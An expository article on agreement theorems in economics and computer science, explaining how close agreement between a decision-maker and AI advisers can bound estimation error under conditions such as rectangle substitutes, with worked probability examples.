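# How agreement among multiple AI advisers limits a decision-maker's estimation error

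## The decision-maker's estimate and the error to be limited

Agreement theorems are results in economics and theoretical computer science about parties who hold different information and compare their estimates of the same quantity. Robert Aumann proved the first in 1976. He showed that if two honest, rational people start from the same assumptions, and each one's opinion on a topic is common knowledge between them, then their opinions must be equal. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, later showed that such people can get close to agreement in a fairly short conversation, however much each of them knows. Neither result establishes whether the shared opinion is accurate. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, found a condition under which close agreement puts both parties near the estimate they would have reached by pooling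 everything they know. Such a result is useful to a person who consults AI systems because they can compare the systems' answers in minutes but can't feasibly inspect everything that went into them.

### Actions, signals and a common prior

The decision-maker chooses one action from a list. How well each action turns out depends on a state of the world that nobody can observe at the time, such as whether a patient has a certain disease. A utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every combination of action and state. The range is only a choice of scale, since any bounded payoffs can be shifted and rescaled to fit it.

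*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses this setting for a person who talks to several AI models before acting. The person and the models may each have information that the other lacks. In this version, the models all have the same data, so one decision-maker and one adviser are enough for now.

A party's signal is the private information it holds about the case at hand, and it can be very large. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a physician and a diagnostic AI. The physician's signal includes medical training, past experience and whatever came up in the consultation. The AI's signal includes textbooks, historical records and patterns from earlier patients. The parties can't convey signals this large in conversation, so they exchange something much smaller, usually their current estimates.

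To turn a signal into an estimate, a party has to know how signals relate to outcomes. The theory assumes that all parties know this through a common prior, which is a correct probability distribution over signals and outcomes. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives a simple example. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and a test comes up positive ten times as often in people who have it as in people who don't. A positive result raises a person's probability of having the disease to about 1%. With five tests, the prior also has to include how their results are related. If a false positive on one test makes a false positive on another more likely, someone who treats the tests as independent will become too confident. The common prior includes every such relationship, within each party's signal and between the signals of different parties. That is a lot to assume about a person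 and a language model, and Aaronson notes that much of the criticism of Aumann's theorem has targeted this assumption.

A party's estimate of a quantity is the quantity's expected value given what the party knows at that moment. This is the average of the quantity over all the cases in which the party would have exactly this information, weighted by the common prior. When a message arrives, the party learns more and updates its estimate. The decision-maker needs one estimate for each action, which is that action's expected utility.

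An estimate in this sense is always calculated correctly, which real people often fail to do. Amin and colleagues model a decision-maker who treats an AI's recommendation as independent evidence even though it partly rests on facts the decision-maker already has. They find that an informative recommendation can then make decisions worse, because the decision-maker counts the shared facts twice. This cannot happen to someone who calculates correctly, because they can always ignore the recommendation and do as well as before.

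### Two tests for one treatment

Suppose a treatment succeeds in half of all patients. Two independent tests help predict whether it will work, and each is equally likely to come out good or bad. A good result raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points, and a bad result lowers it by 25. The decision-maker knows the first test's result and the adviser knows the second's. There are four possible cases, each with probability one quarter. The last column gives the pooled estimate, which is the expected value given all parties' signals.

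| First test | Second test | Decision-maker's estimate | Adviser's estimate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| good | bad | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| bad | good | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| bad | bad | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A decision-maker with a good first test cannot tell the first row from the second, and 0.75 is the average of the two pooled estimates, 1 and 0.5. More generally, a party's present estimate always equals its expectation of its own better-informed future estimate, an observation Aaronson credits to Robin Hanson. So the decision-maker may be quite sure that the estimate is off without knowing whether it is too high or too low.

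The example belongs to a family that Neyman describes. In this family, the quantity of interest (here the chance of success) is a sum of independent pieces of evidence, and each party has some of the pieces. A party's estimate is the sum of the pieces it has and the average values of the pieces it lacks, so its distance from the pooled estimate depends only on the missing pieces. The example has one missing piece, and its size is always 0.25.

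### Estimate, pooled estimate and outcome

In the second row, the first test is good and the second is bad. The decision-maker's estimate is 0.75 and the pooled estimate is 0.5. The outcome differs from both, since it is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it fails.

Estimation error is the distance between a party's estimate and the pooled estimate. In this row it is 0.25. The theory bounds this error but not the distance between either estimate and the outcome.

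The literature's vocabulary can obscure the difference between matching the pooled estimate and predicting the outcome. Frongillo and colleagues call a party accurate when the average squared distance from its estimate to the pooled estimate is small, and they sometimes call the pooled estimate the "truth". Their reason is fair, since the parties cannot hope for a better estimate than the one that all their information supports. But that information may be of little use. Suppose both tests are worthless and both parties know it. Each party estimates 0.5, the pooled estimate is 0.5 and the estimation error is zero, yet the treatment still fails in half of all patients and nobody can tell which half. Aaronson acknowledges the same limit in his own analysis, where he calls it "irrelevant" whether the parties' expectations match external reality.

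A small estimation error means that the decision-maker has missed little of what the adviser had to offer. Finding out how much the adviser had to offer requires separately checking the advice against results.

### Splitting the squared error

The three numbers obey a simple identity, on which most of the later proofs depend. Write Y for the outcome, P for the pooled estimate and D for the decision-maker's estimate, and let E[…] stand for the average over all cases. Then

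E[(Y − D)²] = E[(Y − P)²] + E[(P − D)²].

The left side is the decision-maker's average squared distance from the outcome. The first term on the right is the part that would remain even if the parties shared everything. The second is the average squared estimation error.

To prove this, we write Y − D as (Y − P) + (P − D), square it, and take the average. The two squares give the two terms on the right, and the remaining term is twice the average of the product (Y − P)(P − D). Given both signals, P − D is a fixed number and Y − P averages to zero, because P is by definition the average of Y given both signals. The product therefore averages to zero for each pair of signals, and so also overall.

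In the two-test example, the left side is 0.1875. An estimate based on both test results has an average squared distance from the outcome of 0.125. The squared distance is zero when the tests match, because the outcome is then certain, and 0.25 when they conflict. The remaining 0.0625 is the square of the estimation error, which is 0.25. Two thirds of the decision-maker's average squared distance from the outcome is therefore due to chance, which no adviser with these tests could remove.

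Frongillo and colleagues call the identity the Pythagorean theorem, and the name fits the geometry. We can treat random quantities as points in a space where the squared distance between two points is their average squared difference. Neyman proves that, in this space, an estimate from less information is the perpendicular projection of the estimate from more information. So Y, P and D form a triangle with its right angle at P, and the line from Y to D is the longest side.

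The identity also holds for any three quantities where the second is the expected value of the first given some information, and the third depends only on that information. For example, the first can be the pooled estimate, the second the decision-maker's estimate after hearing a message, and the third the decision-maker's estimate before hearing it. The average squared estimation error before the message then equals the average squared error after it plus the average squared size of the revision. A message therefore cannot increase the average squared estimation error, although in a single case it may move the decision-maker's estimate further from the pooled estimate.

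The estimation error also has an economic interpretation. Amin and colleagues define the value of a signal as the most it can reduce someone's expected loss, and the marginal value of an AI adviser's signal as the most it can further reduce the loss of a person who already has their own signal. When the loss is squared error, this marginal value equals the average squared estimation error. A bound on the error therefore limits how much the decision-maker could still gain by learning the adviser's full signal.

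### What the error costs in decisions

Squared error is convenient for proofs, but the decision-maker cares about choosing well. The relevant quantity is regret, the expected utility that the decision-maker loses by acting on an estimate instead of the pooled estimate. Write D(a) for the decision-maker's estimate of the utility of action a and P(a) for the pooled estimate of it. Suppose that for every action the two differ by at most e. The decision-maker takes the action c with the highest D, while the best action by the pooled estimates is b. Then

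P(b) ≤ D(b) + e ≤ D(c) + e

D(c) + e ≤ P(c) + 2e.

So the regret, P(b) − P(c), is at most 2e, because the decision-maker may underestimate the best action by up to e and also overestimate the chosen action by up to e. Suppose the pooled estimates of two actions are 0.6 and 0.4 and the decision-maker estimates 0.5 for each. Then e is 0.1, and if the decision-maker breaks the tie by choosing the worse action, the regret is 0.2. If e varies from case to case, expected regret is at most twice the average of e, where e is the largest error among the actions in each case.

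Collina and colleagues use this step inside a longer proof. Their benchmark is the "first-best utility", the expected utility of a decision-maker who has both signals and always takes the best action, which no conversation can beat. Their decision-maker falls short of this benchmark by twice the estimation error, plus a small extra loss. The extra loss arises because the decision-maker chooses at random, with probabilities that rise steeply with the estimates (a softmax rule), rather than always taking the top-rated action. It is at most the natural logarithm of the number of actions, divided by a steepness parameter. With ten actions and a steepness of 100, this limit is about 0.023.

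In the example of the two tests, suppose treating is worth its chance of success and waiting is worth 0.6 whatever the tests show. A decision-maker with both results treats only when both are good, for an expected utility of 0.7. A decision-maker with only the first result treats whenever it is good, since treating is then worth 0.75 on average, more than the 0.6 from waiting. This is right in the first row of the table, but in the second row treating is worth only 0.5, so the decision-maker loses 0.1 by treating. When the first test is bad, the decision-maker waits, which is right in both remaining rows. The mistake happens in a quarter of cases, so it reduces expected utility by 0.025, from 0.7 to 0.675.

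The general bound is much looser than this, allowing a regret of 0.5 when e is 0.25. The decision-maker knows the value of waiting exactly, so only one of the two errors can occur and the bound halves to 0.25. The actual regret is smaller still because waiting is worth only 0.1 more than treating in the row where the choice goes wrong. If waiting were worth 0.74, the same mistake would produce a regret of 0.24, close to the limit. In the other three rows, the estimate is just as far off but causes no regret because it falls on the correct side of 0.6.

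The decision-maker also cannot detect the mistake from experience with a single patient. In the second row, the treatment still works half the time. If the decision-maker treats the patient and the patient recovers, the decision-maker has no reason to suspect that waiting was the better choice.

To be of much use, the bound must help a decision-maker who doesn't know the estimation error. Computing the error requires the pooled estimate, which depends on the adviser's signal, and the decision-maker sees only the adviser's estimate. The decision-maker learns little from one matching pair of estimates on its own. Neyman gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two people each see one flip come up heads, and each now puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the pooled estimate is also 2/3 and neither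 has any error. If they saw different flips, the pooled estimate is 3/4 and both are too low. In the two-test example, matching estimates don't help at all, because the decision-maker's error is 0.25 in every row, whether or not the adviser gives the same number. Under what conditions can the parties' agreement show that the estimation error is small?

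## What it means for advisers to agree

One matching pair of estimates shows little, so agreement here means closeness over many cases. Write D for the decision-maker's estimate and A for the adviser's. Their mean squared gap is

g = E[(D − A)²],

where the average covers every possible case, weighted by the common prior. The parties agree when g is small. In the two-test example, the estimates match in half of all cases and differ by 0.5 in the other half, so g is half of 0.25, or 0.125.

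The decision-maker can measure g without knowing the pooled estimate. This requires only a record of both parties' estimates in past cases, even if the outcomes are missing. The record doesn't have to be very long. If g is 0.01, the average squared gap over 400 independent cases has a standard error of at most 0.005.

Frongillo and colleagues say that two parties "ε-agree" when g/4 is at most ε. If two estimates differ by d, each is d/2 from their midpoint, so g/4 is the average squared distance from either estimate to the midpoint. Aaronson uses ε for the gap itself. An ε of 0.01 therefore means estimates within one percentage point of each other in his paper, but in theirs it allows a g of 0.04, which corresponds to a typical gap of 20 percentage points.

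### Stricter and looser definitions

A stricter definition would require the gap to be at most ε in every case, which makes g at most ε². The reverse doesn't hold, because the average can be small even when a few gaps are large. If two parties match exactly in 99% of cases and differ by 0.5 in the rest, g is only 0.0025. The stricter definition may also require too much communication. Aaronson conjectures that for some quantities the parties could meet it only by exchanging a number of bits proportional to the size of their signals.

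Aaronson's own definition of agreement allows exceptions, requiring only that the gap be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds whenever g is at most δε², because if gaps larger than ε had a probability above δ, they alone would make g exceed that limit. Conversely, agreement in Aaronson's sense implies that g is at most ε² + δ, since gaps within ε add at most ε² and the exceptions add at most δ, as no gap is larger than 1. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, a g of 0.0005 is enough for agreement, but agreement guarantees only that g is at most 0.06.

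The parties might instead compare only the actions they recommend. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) counts two parties as agreeing on actions when each thinks the other's recommendation is at most ε worse than its own. Suppose again that waiting is worth 0.6 and treating is worth its chance of success. Parties who estimate that chance at 0.65 and 0.95 both recommend treatment despite a gap of 0.3, so matching recommendations don't show that g is small. Parties who estimate 0.59 and 0.61 recommend different actions, but each thinks the other's choice is only 0.01 worse, so they agree for any ε of at least 0.01.

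The squared gap between two estimates is a poor measure of disagreement when small probabilities matter. Frongillo and colleagues give the example of two people who put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 100. The squared gap is about 0.0001, yet most people would call this a serious disagreement. The paper extends its results to other measures that reflect such disagreements. The squared gap is adequate for expected utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, because regret depends on the differences between estimates, not their ratios.

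### Matching numbers in a single case

In the two-test example, the decision-maker's error is 0.25 whether or not the adviser's number matches, so agreement in a single case is no sign of a smaller error. When both tests are good, the decision-maker should move from 0.75 to 1, because the adviser's 0.75 reveals that the second test was good too. The natural mistake is to keep the estimate of 0.75 and feel surer of it because the numbers match. Averaging the two numbers gives the right answer when the tests conflict, but it leaves the estimate at 0.75 when both are good. The decision-maker has to work out what the adviser must have seen to give that number, and then recalculate.

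Two parties can therefore start with the same estimate and both move away from it once they talk. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a 1982 economics paper, describes a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time, where the favoured side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Someone flips it twice. Two people each see one of the flips, chosen at random, and don't know which the other saw. Both see heads, so both put the chance that the coin favours heads at 90%. When one of them announces this, the other moves to about 94%, because the two may have seen different flips. Once the second person announces the new figure, the first adopts it, and further announcements change nothing.

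The two-test example also settles after two announcements. Suppose the decision-maker speaks first and says 0.75. The adviser now knows that the first test was good and combines this with the second result to get either 1 or 0.5. When the adviser announces that number, the decision-maker can tell how the second test came out and adopts the same estimate. In this example, they settle on the pooled estimate.

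Before the reply comes, the decision-maker considers 1 and 0.5 equally likely, so the expected reply is 0.75. Aaronson shows that, in general, someone who has just announced an estimate should expect the listener's new estimate to equal it on average, however far apart their estimates were before. If one person puts a probability at 5% and another answers 90%, the second should expect the first to move to 90% on average, whereas in an ordinary argument most people would be pleased with a move to 15%.

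### The agreement theorems

Aumann's theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) applies to estimates that are common knowledge, meaning that both people know the two estimates, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

Under a common prior, such estimates must be equal. The decision-maker's estimate is the same number in every case that is still possible given what is common knowledge. Within each group of these cases that share the same decision-maker's signal, the quantity averages that number, so it also averages that number over all the cases. Grouping the same cases by the adviser's signal shows that the quantity's average over all of them is also the adviser's estimate. Both estimates equal the same average, so they equal each other.

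Aumann also gave an example in which two people know each other's estimates of an event's probability and still differ. There are four equally likely cases, and the event happens in cases 1 and 4. The decision-maker knows only whether the case is among the first two or the last two. The adviser knows only whether it is case 4. In case 1, the decision-maker's estimate is 1/2 and the adviser's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's estimate. But the estimates are not common knowledge, because the adviser can't rule out case 3, where the decision-maker would not know whether the adviser's estimate was 1/3 or 1.

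If they announce their estimates in turn, the difference eventually disappears. The decision-maker first says 1/2. The adviser learns nothing from this, because the decision-maker would say 1/2 in all four cases. The adviser then says 1/3, which rules out case 4. The decision-maker says 1/2 again. In case 3, the decision-maker would have said 0 after ruling out case 4, so the adviser rules out case 3 and moves to 1/2.

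Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that an exchange like this always ends in agreement after finitely many steps, provided that each party has finitely many possible signals. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they describe an exchange as having ended when neither party changes their mind afterwards. The exchange can look deadlocked until then, because for any number n, they could construct an example in which both parties repeat the same conflicting estimates for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n.

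An exchange can take several rounds partly because an estimate doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Aumann describes two people who each toss the same coin several times, without knowing how many tosses the other made. At the start, they consider every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. One gets three heads in four tosses and estimates a 2/3 chance of heads on the next toss. The other gets one head in four and estimates 1/3. But someone who got heads on a single toss would also estimate 2/3, so the listener can't tell how much to revise their own estimate. The two have to keep announcing revised estimates until they match.

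A finite conversation can still be much too long to be useful. Aaronson proved that 1/(δε²) messages are always enough to bring the gap between the parties' estimates to at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε and δ both at 0.1, this is 1,000 messages, regardless of how much the parties know.

### Why the exchange must settle

The reason is easiest to see with an imaginary observer who shares the common prior and hears every message but has no signal. When the decision-maker announces an estimate D, the observer knows only that this is one of the cases in which the decision-maker would announce D at this point. The quantity's average over those cases is D, so the observer adopts D as their own estimate.

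The adviser has also heard D and combines it with a private signal to get A. When the adviser announces A, the observer's estimate moves from D to A. By the identity for squared errors, this reduces the observer's mean squared error by E[(D − A)²], the mean squared gap between the parties just before the adviser spoke. The same happens when the decision-maker replies.

So every message sent while g is large takes a large amount off the observer's squared error. This error is at most 0.25 to begin with, because no quantity between 0 and 1 has a larger variance, and it can't fall below zero. After the first announcement, fewer than 25 messages can therefore come at a moment when g is above 0.01. The two-test example uses up half of the available 0.25 in two messages:

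| Announcements so far | Mean squared gap | Observer's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| decision-maker's estimate | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| adviser's reply | 0 | 0.125 |

The adviser's reply lowers the observer's error by 0.0625, which equals the gap in the previous row. The remaining error of 0.125 is due to chance.

Aaronson's bound follows from the same reasoning. If the gap exceeds ε with probability at least δ, then g is more than δε². He tracks the average square of the parties' estimates, which rises by more than δε² with each message sent while this holds. That average cannot exceed 1, so there are at most 1/(δε²) such messages. Starting instead from a largest possible error of 0.25 would cut the 1,000 messages in the earlier example to about 250.

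The standard exchange sometimes needs many messages. Aaronson constructs a quantity from products that each combine one bit of the decision-maker's signal with one bit of the adviser's. A bit is useless to its holder until the matching bit arrives. Each announcement resolves one disagreement and creates another, and the parties need almost 1/ε² messages. He also shows that in this example they could agree after two messages if they sent many bits at once and made some of them noisier than others.

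The accounting limits how many messages the parties can send while g is large, but not when they send them. Aaronson notes that two parties may nearly agree for many steps and then disagree violently at the next, so a small g partway through a conversation may be temporary. Frongillo and colleagues have the parties use the prior to calculate in advance which step, up to a fixed limit, will have the smallest g, and stop there.

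### Low, medium or high

An exact estimate can have unlimited digits, so even a few messages might involve a huge amount of communication. To rule this out, Aaronson designed a version with only three possible messages, so each fits in two bits. On each turn, the speaker says "high" if their own estimate is more than ε/4 above the observer's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. Both parties can calculate the observer's current estimate because it depends only on the prior and the transcript.

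If the parties' estimates are more than ε apart, at least one of them is more than ε/2 from the observer's. If that party is the speaker, the message is "high" or "low", and the observer's estimate moves by more than ε/4, because the new estimate is an average of numbers that all lie at least that far to one side of the old one. If that party is the listener, either the listener is still far from the observer on the next turn and moves the observer's estimate then, or the speaker's message has already shifted the listener's or the observer's estimate substantially. So whenever such gaps are common enough, someone's average squared error falls by at least a fixed amount, which can happen only a limited number of times.

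The number of messages is still at most a constant times 1/(δε²), but the constant in Aaronson's proof is 3,072. With ε and δ at 0.1, this guarantees agreement only after about three million messages. Aaronson says he didn't try to optimise the constant. The two-test example needs only two messages. The observer's estimate starts at 0.5. A decision-maker with a good first test says "high", which raises the observer's estimate to 0.75. The adviser then says "high" if its own estimate is now 1, or "low" if it is 0.5, and everyone has the pooled estimate.

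### Agreement on a poor estimate

In *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) distinguish whether two parties will agree from whether their agreement combines what they know. The theorems of Aumann, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, and Aaronson concern only whether the parties will agree. Kong and Schoenebeck call it a "false consensus" when parties agree without having combined their information.

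This happens in a mild form to the two people with the biased coin. They settle on 94%, but the pooled estimate is 90% if they saw the same flip and about 99% if they saw different ones. They can't learn whether they saw the same flip by announcing their estimates.

The same LessWrong review has a more extreme example. Two people each roll a fair die in private and estimate the chance that the rolls match. Whatever they roll, both say 1/6, so their mean squared gap is zero. Since neither announcement depends on the roll, they learn nothing from the exchange. The pooled estimate is 1 if the rolls match and 0 if they don't.

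Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis argued that such cases are rare. If the probabilities are drawn at random, with probability 1 a single exchange of exact estimates brings both parties to the pooled estimate. This is because even slightly uneven dice, whose six faces have different probabilities between 16.4% and 17.0%, lead to a different estimate for each roll, so anyone who hears the exact figure can tell what the speaker rolled.

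This is little help to a decision-maker who relies on approximate agreement. With the uneven dice, g is below 0.00001 before anyone speaks, so parties who stop once they are close will stop immediately, with their error almost unchanged. Rounding also removes the information, since both parties would say "medium" in Aaronson's three-message version with ε at 0.05.

Aaronson's results also imply that false consensus isn't limited to a few odd examples. Suppose the quantity depends on the two signals in a random way. To get within 0.1 of the pooled estimate with high probability, the parties would have to exchange a number of bits proportional to the size of their signals, but the number they need to agree with each other doesn't depend on that size. If the signals are large enough, the parties will agree long before they have exchanged enough bits to be accurate. Agreement can therefore guarantee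 a small estimation error only if there is some restriction on how the signals relate to the quantity and to each other.

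## When one adviser's information can stand in for another's

*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) calls signals substitutes when each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements when each is worth more. In its examples, a barometer reading and a look at the sky are substitutes for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, because either helps on its own but adds less once the person has the other. Temperature and dew point are complements, because each alone is a poor guide to rain, but together they show how humid the air is, and rain is likely when the two are close. The two dice from the false-consensus example are also complements, since each roll is useful only to someone who knows the other. Agreement is a poor guide when parties have complementary signals, so the signals need to be restricted to some version of substitutes.

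### What a signal is worth

A signal's value here is how much it lowers the average squared distance between someone's estimate and the outcome. As before, Y is the outcome, P is the pooled estimate, D is the decision-maker's estimate and A is the adviser's. O is the estimate of the imaginary observer, who has no signal. Before anyone speaks, O is the average of Y over all cases.

If the observer learned the adviser's signal, the observer's estimate would move from O to A. By the identity for squared errors, the average squared distance from the outcome would fall by E[(A − O)²]. If the decision-maker learned the same signal, their estimate would move from D to P, and the fall would be E[(P − D)²]. The two parties' signals are substitutes if

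E[(P − D)²] ≤ E[(A − O)²],

and complements if the inequality points the other way. Signals that give equality count as both.

The definition is symmetric between the adviser and the decision-maker, even though it seems to single out the adviser's signal. Adding E[(D − O)²], the value of the decision-maker's own signal, to both sides makes the left side E[(P − O)²], the value of both signals together. So the signals are substitutes exactly when their combined value is no more than the sum of their separate values.

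The left side of the inequality is also the decision-maker's average squared estimation error, and the right side is the variance of the adviser's estimates. A decision-maker who knows that the signals are substitutes can therefore bound this error using only the adviser's record. If the adviser's estimates hardly change from case to case, the decision-maker's average squared error must be small.

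An adviser with exactly the decision-maker's signal meets the definition trivially, since P then equals D and the left side is zero. The two medical tests are a borderline case, because the second test is worth 0.0625 both to someone with no test results and to someone who has the first result.

The standard example of failure is the exclusive-or of two random bits. The decision-maker and the adviser each toss a fair coin in private, and Y is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Seeing either coin alone leaves the chance that Y is 1 at 1/2, so D, A and O are always 1/2. The adviser's signal is worth nothing to the observer, but it is worth 1/4 to the decision-maker because it moves the estimate from 1/2 to the right answer. The mean squared gap is zero, yet the estimation error is always 0.5.

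### Why the whole signal is not enough to check

Frongillo and colleagues show that this inequality alone is not enough to make agreement informative, using an example in which a shared fact masks an exclusive-or.

Both parties see the same fair coin, and each also sees one private bit. If the coin lands heads, the two bits match 90% of the time. If it lands tails, they differ 90% of the time. The quantity is again 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. A single private bit doesn't help either party estimate the quantity, so both rely on the coin and estimate 0.1 after heads and 0.9 after tails. Their estimates are always identical, but the quantity is always 0 or 1, so both are off by 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and by 0.9 in the tenth.

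The signals still count as substitutes. The adviser's signal would move the observer from 0.5 to 0.1 or 0.9, which is worth 0.4², or 0.16. Its value to the decision-maker is only 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09. Most of what the adviser could tell the observer is the result of the coin toss, which the decision-maker has already seen. This redundant part outweighs the complementary part.

Now suppose the adviser mentions that the coin landed heads. The decision-maker learns nothing from this, and neither party's estimate changes. But the observer now knows the result too, and only the pair of bits remains private. The adviser's signal is then worth nothing to the observer but still worth 0.09 to the decision-maker, so the signals have become complements. To rule out such cases, Frongillo and colleagues require the inequality to also hold after any partial disclosure of either signal.

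### Rectangle substitutes

The possible pairs of signals form a table, with a row for each signal the adviser might have and a column for each signal the decision-maker might have. A message depends only on the speaker's signal and the messages before it, so the adviser's messages can only cross out whole rows, and the decision-maker's can only cross out whole columns. This leaves every combination of the remaining rows and columns. Such a set is called a rectangle, even if its rows or columns aren't next to each other.

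The signals satisfy rectangle substitutes if, for every rectangle R that has a positive probability,

E[(Y − D)² | R] − E[(Y − P)² | R] ≤ E[(Y − O)² | R] − E[(Y − A)² | R].

The notation "| R" means that the average covers only the cases in R. D, A and O now stand for the estimates that the decision-maker, the adviser and the observer would have if they also knew that the case was in R. The four terms are all average squared distances from the outcome:

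- E[(Y − D)² | R] is the distance for the decision-maker, who knows R and their own signal.
- E[(Y − P)² | R] is what would remain if the decision-maker learned the adviser's signal too.
- E[(Y − O)² | R] is the distance for the observer, who knows only R.
- E[(Y − A)² | R] is what would remain if the observer learned the adviser's signal, and so came to share the adviser's estimate.

The left side is the value of the adviser's signal to the decision-maker, and the right side is its value to the observer, who has only followed the conversation. Whatever the parties have disclosed so far, the rest of the signal must be worth no more to the decision-maker than to the observer.

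The identity for squared errors shortens this to

E[(P − D)² | R] ≤ E[(A − O)² | R].

In the example with the coin and the bits, let R contain the signals that include heads. Then A and O are both 0.1. The left side is 0.09 and the right side is zero, so the condition fails.

A rectangle with only one row or one column always gives equality, because one party then has nothing left to disclose. If each party has two possible signals, the whole table is the only rectangle to check, so the plain definition is enough. With three signals each, there are 16 rectangles to check, and with ten each, more than a million.

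### When the condition holds

The two medical tests belong to a large family of cases in which the pooled estimate is a sum of independent pieces. All of these cases pass every check, even when the parties share some of the pieces. For example, the cost of a building might be the sum of labour, steel and land, where both parties have priced the labour, only the adviser has priced the steel, and only the decision-maker has priced the land.

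To see why the condition holds, suppose the shared pieces are fixed in any given rectangle, so that the decision-maker's error comes entirely from the adviser's private pieces. The adviser's estimate contains those same pieces plus a constant, so it varies exactly as much as the decision-maker's error does. If the shared pieces vary too, the adviser's estimate can only vary more around the observer's, which increases the right side of the condition and leaves the left side unchanged. The condition holds even when the adviser in this family has a great deal to add to what the decision-maker knows.

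Frongillo and colleagues also show that, for any number of signals, a randomly drawn table of probabilities and pooled estimates has a positive chance of satisfying the condition. Their proof constructs one table that meets every inequality by a margin, so all sufficiently similar tables meet them too. In this table, the pooled estimate rises by equal steps with each party's signal, and high signals occur together more often than they would by chance. The condition therefore doesn't require exact values, but the share of tables guaranteed to satisfy it may be tiny.

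### Two kinds of independence

Independence works against the condition if it means that neither signal gives any information about the other, even though people who want a second opinion usually want an independent one. Chen and Waggoner prove that such signals are always complements under squared error. In the geometric picture, the steps from O to A and from O to D are then perpendicular, and the pair is worth at least the sum of the separate worths. The two are equal only when the pooled estimate is a sum of one part from each signal, as with the two medical tests. At the opposite extreme is the exclusive-or, where the coins are unrelated and each is worth nothing without the other.

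Two advisers can also be independent in the sense that, like two instruments measuring the same thing, they make unrelated errors. Their estimates are related because both depend on the truth, but once the true value is known, one estimate doesn't help predict the other. Statisticians call this conditional independence given the outcome. Such advisers may not be substitutes under squared error, although they seem like a natural case because both estimate the same quantity.

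Suppose a machine has a fault in 1% of cases. Two alarms always sound when there is a fault, and each sounds independently in 10% of cases without a fault. The decision-maker hears one alarm and the adviser hears the other. For someone who knows only that one alarm sounded, the probability of a fault is about 9%, since false alarms are much more common than faults. If both alarms sound, the probability is about 50%. If either alarm stays silent, there is no fault.

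The adviser's alarm is worth 0.0008 to the observer and about five times as much, 0.0041, to the decision-maker, so the signals are strong complements. When both alarms sound, the adviser and the decision-maker agree on an estimate of 9%, but the pooled estimate is 50%.

The second signal can be worth more than the first even when the fault isn't rare. Chen and Waggoner give an example in which the event has a prior probability of 90% and each of two signals matches the truth 80% of the time. One signal against the event lowers its probability only to 69%, but two lower it to 36%. The first signal is worth about 0.015 and the second about 0.019. In both examples, the prior is strong enough that the second piece of contrary evidence moves the estimate more than the first.

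### The verdict depends on the loss

Squared error treats a move from 1% to 9% as small and a move from 9% to 50% as large. Logarithmic loss, which weighs these moves differently, is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. In base 2, the loss is one bit if that probability was 50% and about 6.6 bits if it was 1%. A signal's value is again the average amount by which it reduces the loss. For a yes/no outcome, this equals the mutual information between the signal and the outcome, a standard measure of how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

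Write s for the adviser's signal, t for the decision-maker's, and I(s; Y) for the mutual information between s and Y. A bar again means "given". What s reveals about Y and t together can be counted in either order:

I(s; Y) + I(s; t | Y) = I(s; t) + I(s; Y | t).

If the signals are independent given the outcome, then I(s; t | Y) is zero, and

I(s; Y | t) = I(s; Y) − I(s; t).

The left side is the worth of the adviser's signal to the decision-maker, and I(s; Y) is its worth to the observer. The difference is I(s; t), the amount each signal reveals about the other. Mutual information is never negative, so the signal is never worth more to the decision-maker than to the observer.

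For the two alarms, the adviser's signal provides 0.0326 bits to the observer and 0.0283 bits to the decision-maker. The difference of 0.0043 bits is the information one alarm provides about the other. So the alarms are substitutes under logarithmic loss, although they are complements under squared error. Each alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by the same factor of ten, from 1:99 to 10:99 and then to 100:99.

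Chen and Waggoner trace such reversals to two causes. The probabilities alone determine how far each signal moves the estimate, and the loss determines how much a move of a given size matters at different points on the scale. A move of one percentage point matters equally everywhere under squared error, but it matters most near 0 and 1 under logarithmic loss, which makes the first alarm more valuable.

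This result still holds under partial disclosure. Ruling out some of the adviser's signals and some of the decision-maker's leaves the remaining ones independent given the outcome, so Frongillo and colleagues conclude that they satisfy the logarithmic form of the rectangle condition. The theorem that agreement implies a small estimation error also has a logarithmic form, but that form requires the parties to be close by a logarithmic measure. A decision-maker who trusts two advisers because they make unrelated mistakes should therefore not rely on a small mean squared gap.

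### One number in place of a whole signal

Rectangle substitutes is a strong assumption. It implies that if the adviser opens the conversation by announcing an exact estimate, the decision-maker's new estimate is the pooled estimate. Suppose the adviser announces 0.7. The rectangle then contains all of the decision-maker's signals but only the adviser's signals that lead to 0.7. The observer adopts the announced number, so A and O are both 0.7 in every remaining case and E[(A − O)² | R] is zero. By the condition, E[(P − D)² | R] must also be zero, so D equals P.

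So a decision-maker who hears only the adviser's exact estimate does as well as one who hears everything the adviser knows. As before, the decision-maker has to use the common prior to work out what the estimate implies.

The number doesn't have to be exact. If the adviser rounds to the nearest percentage point, all the estimates that round to the same figure lie within a point of each other and of the observer's new estimate. The right side is then at most 0.0001, which also bounds the decision-maker's average squared error. A whole percentage from 0 to 100 fits into seven bits. Frongillo and colleagues use this argument to show that the parties need very little communication under their condition, whereas Aaronson's exchange, in which each message is one of three options, could need millions of messages just to guarantee agreement.

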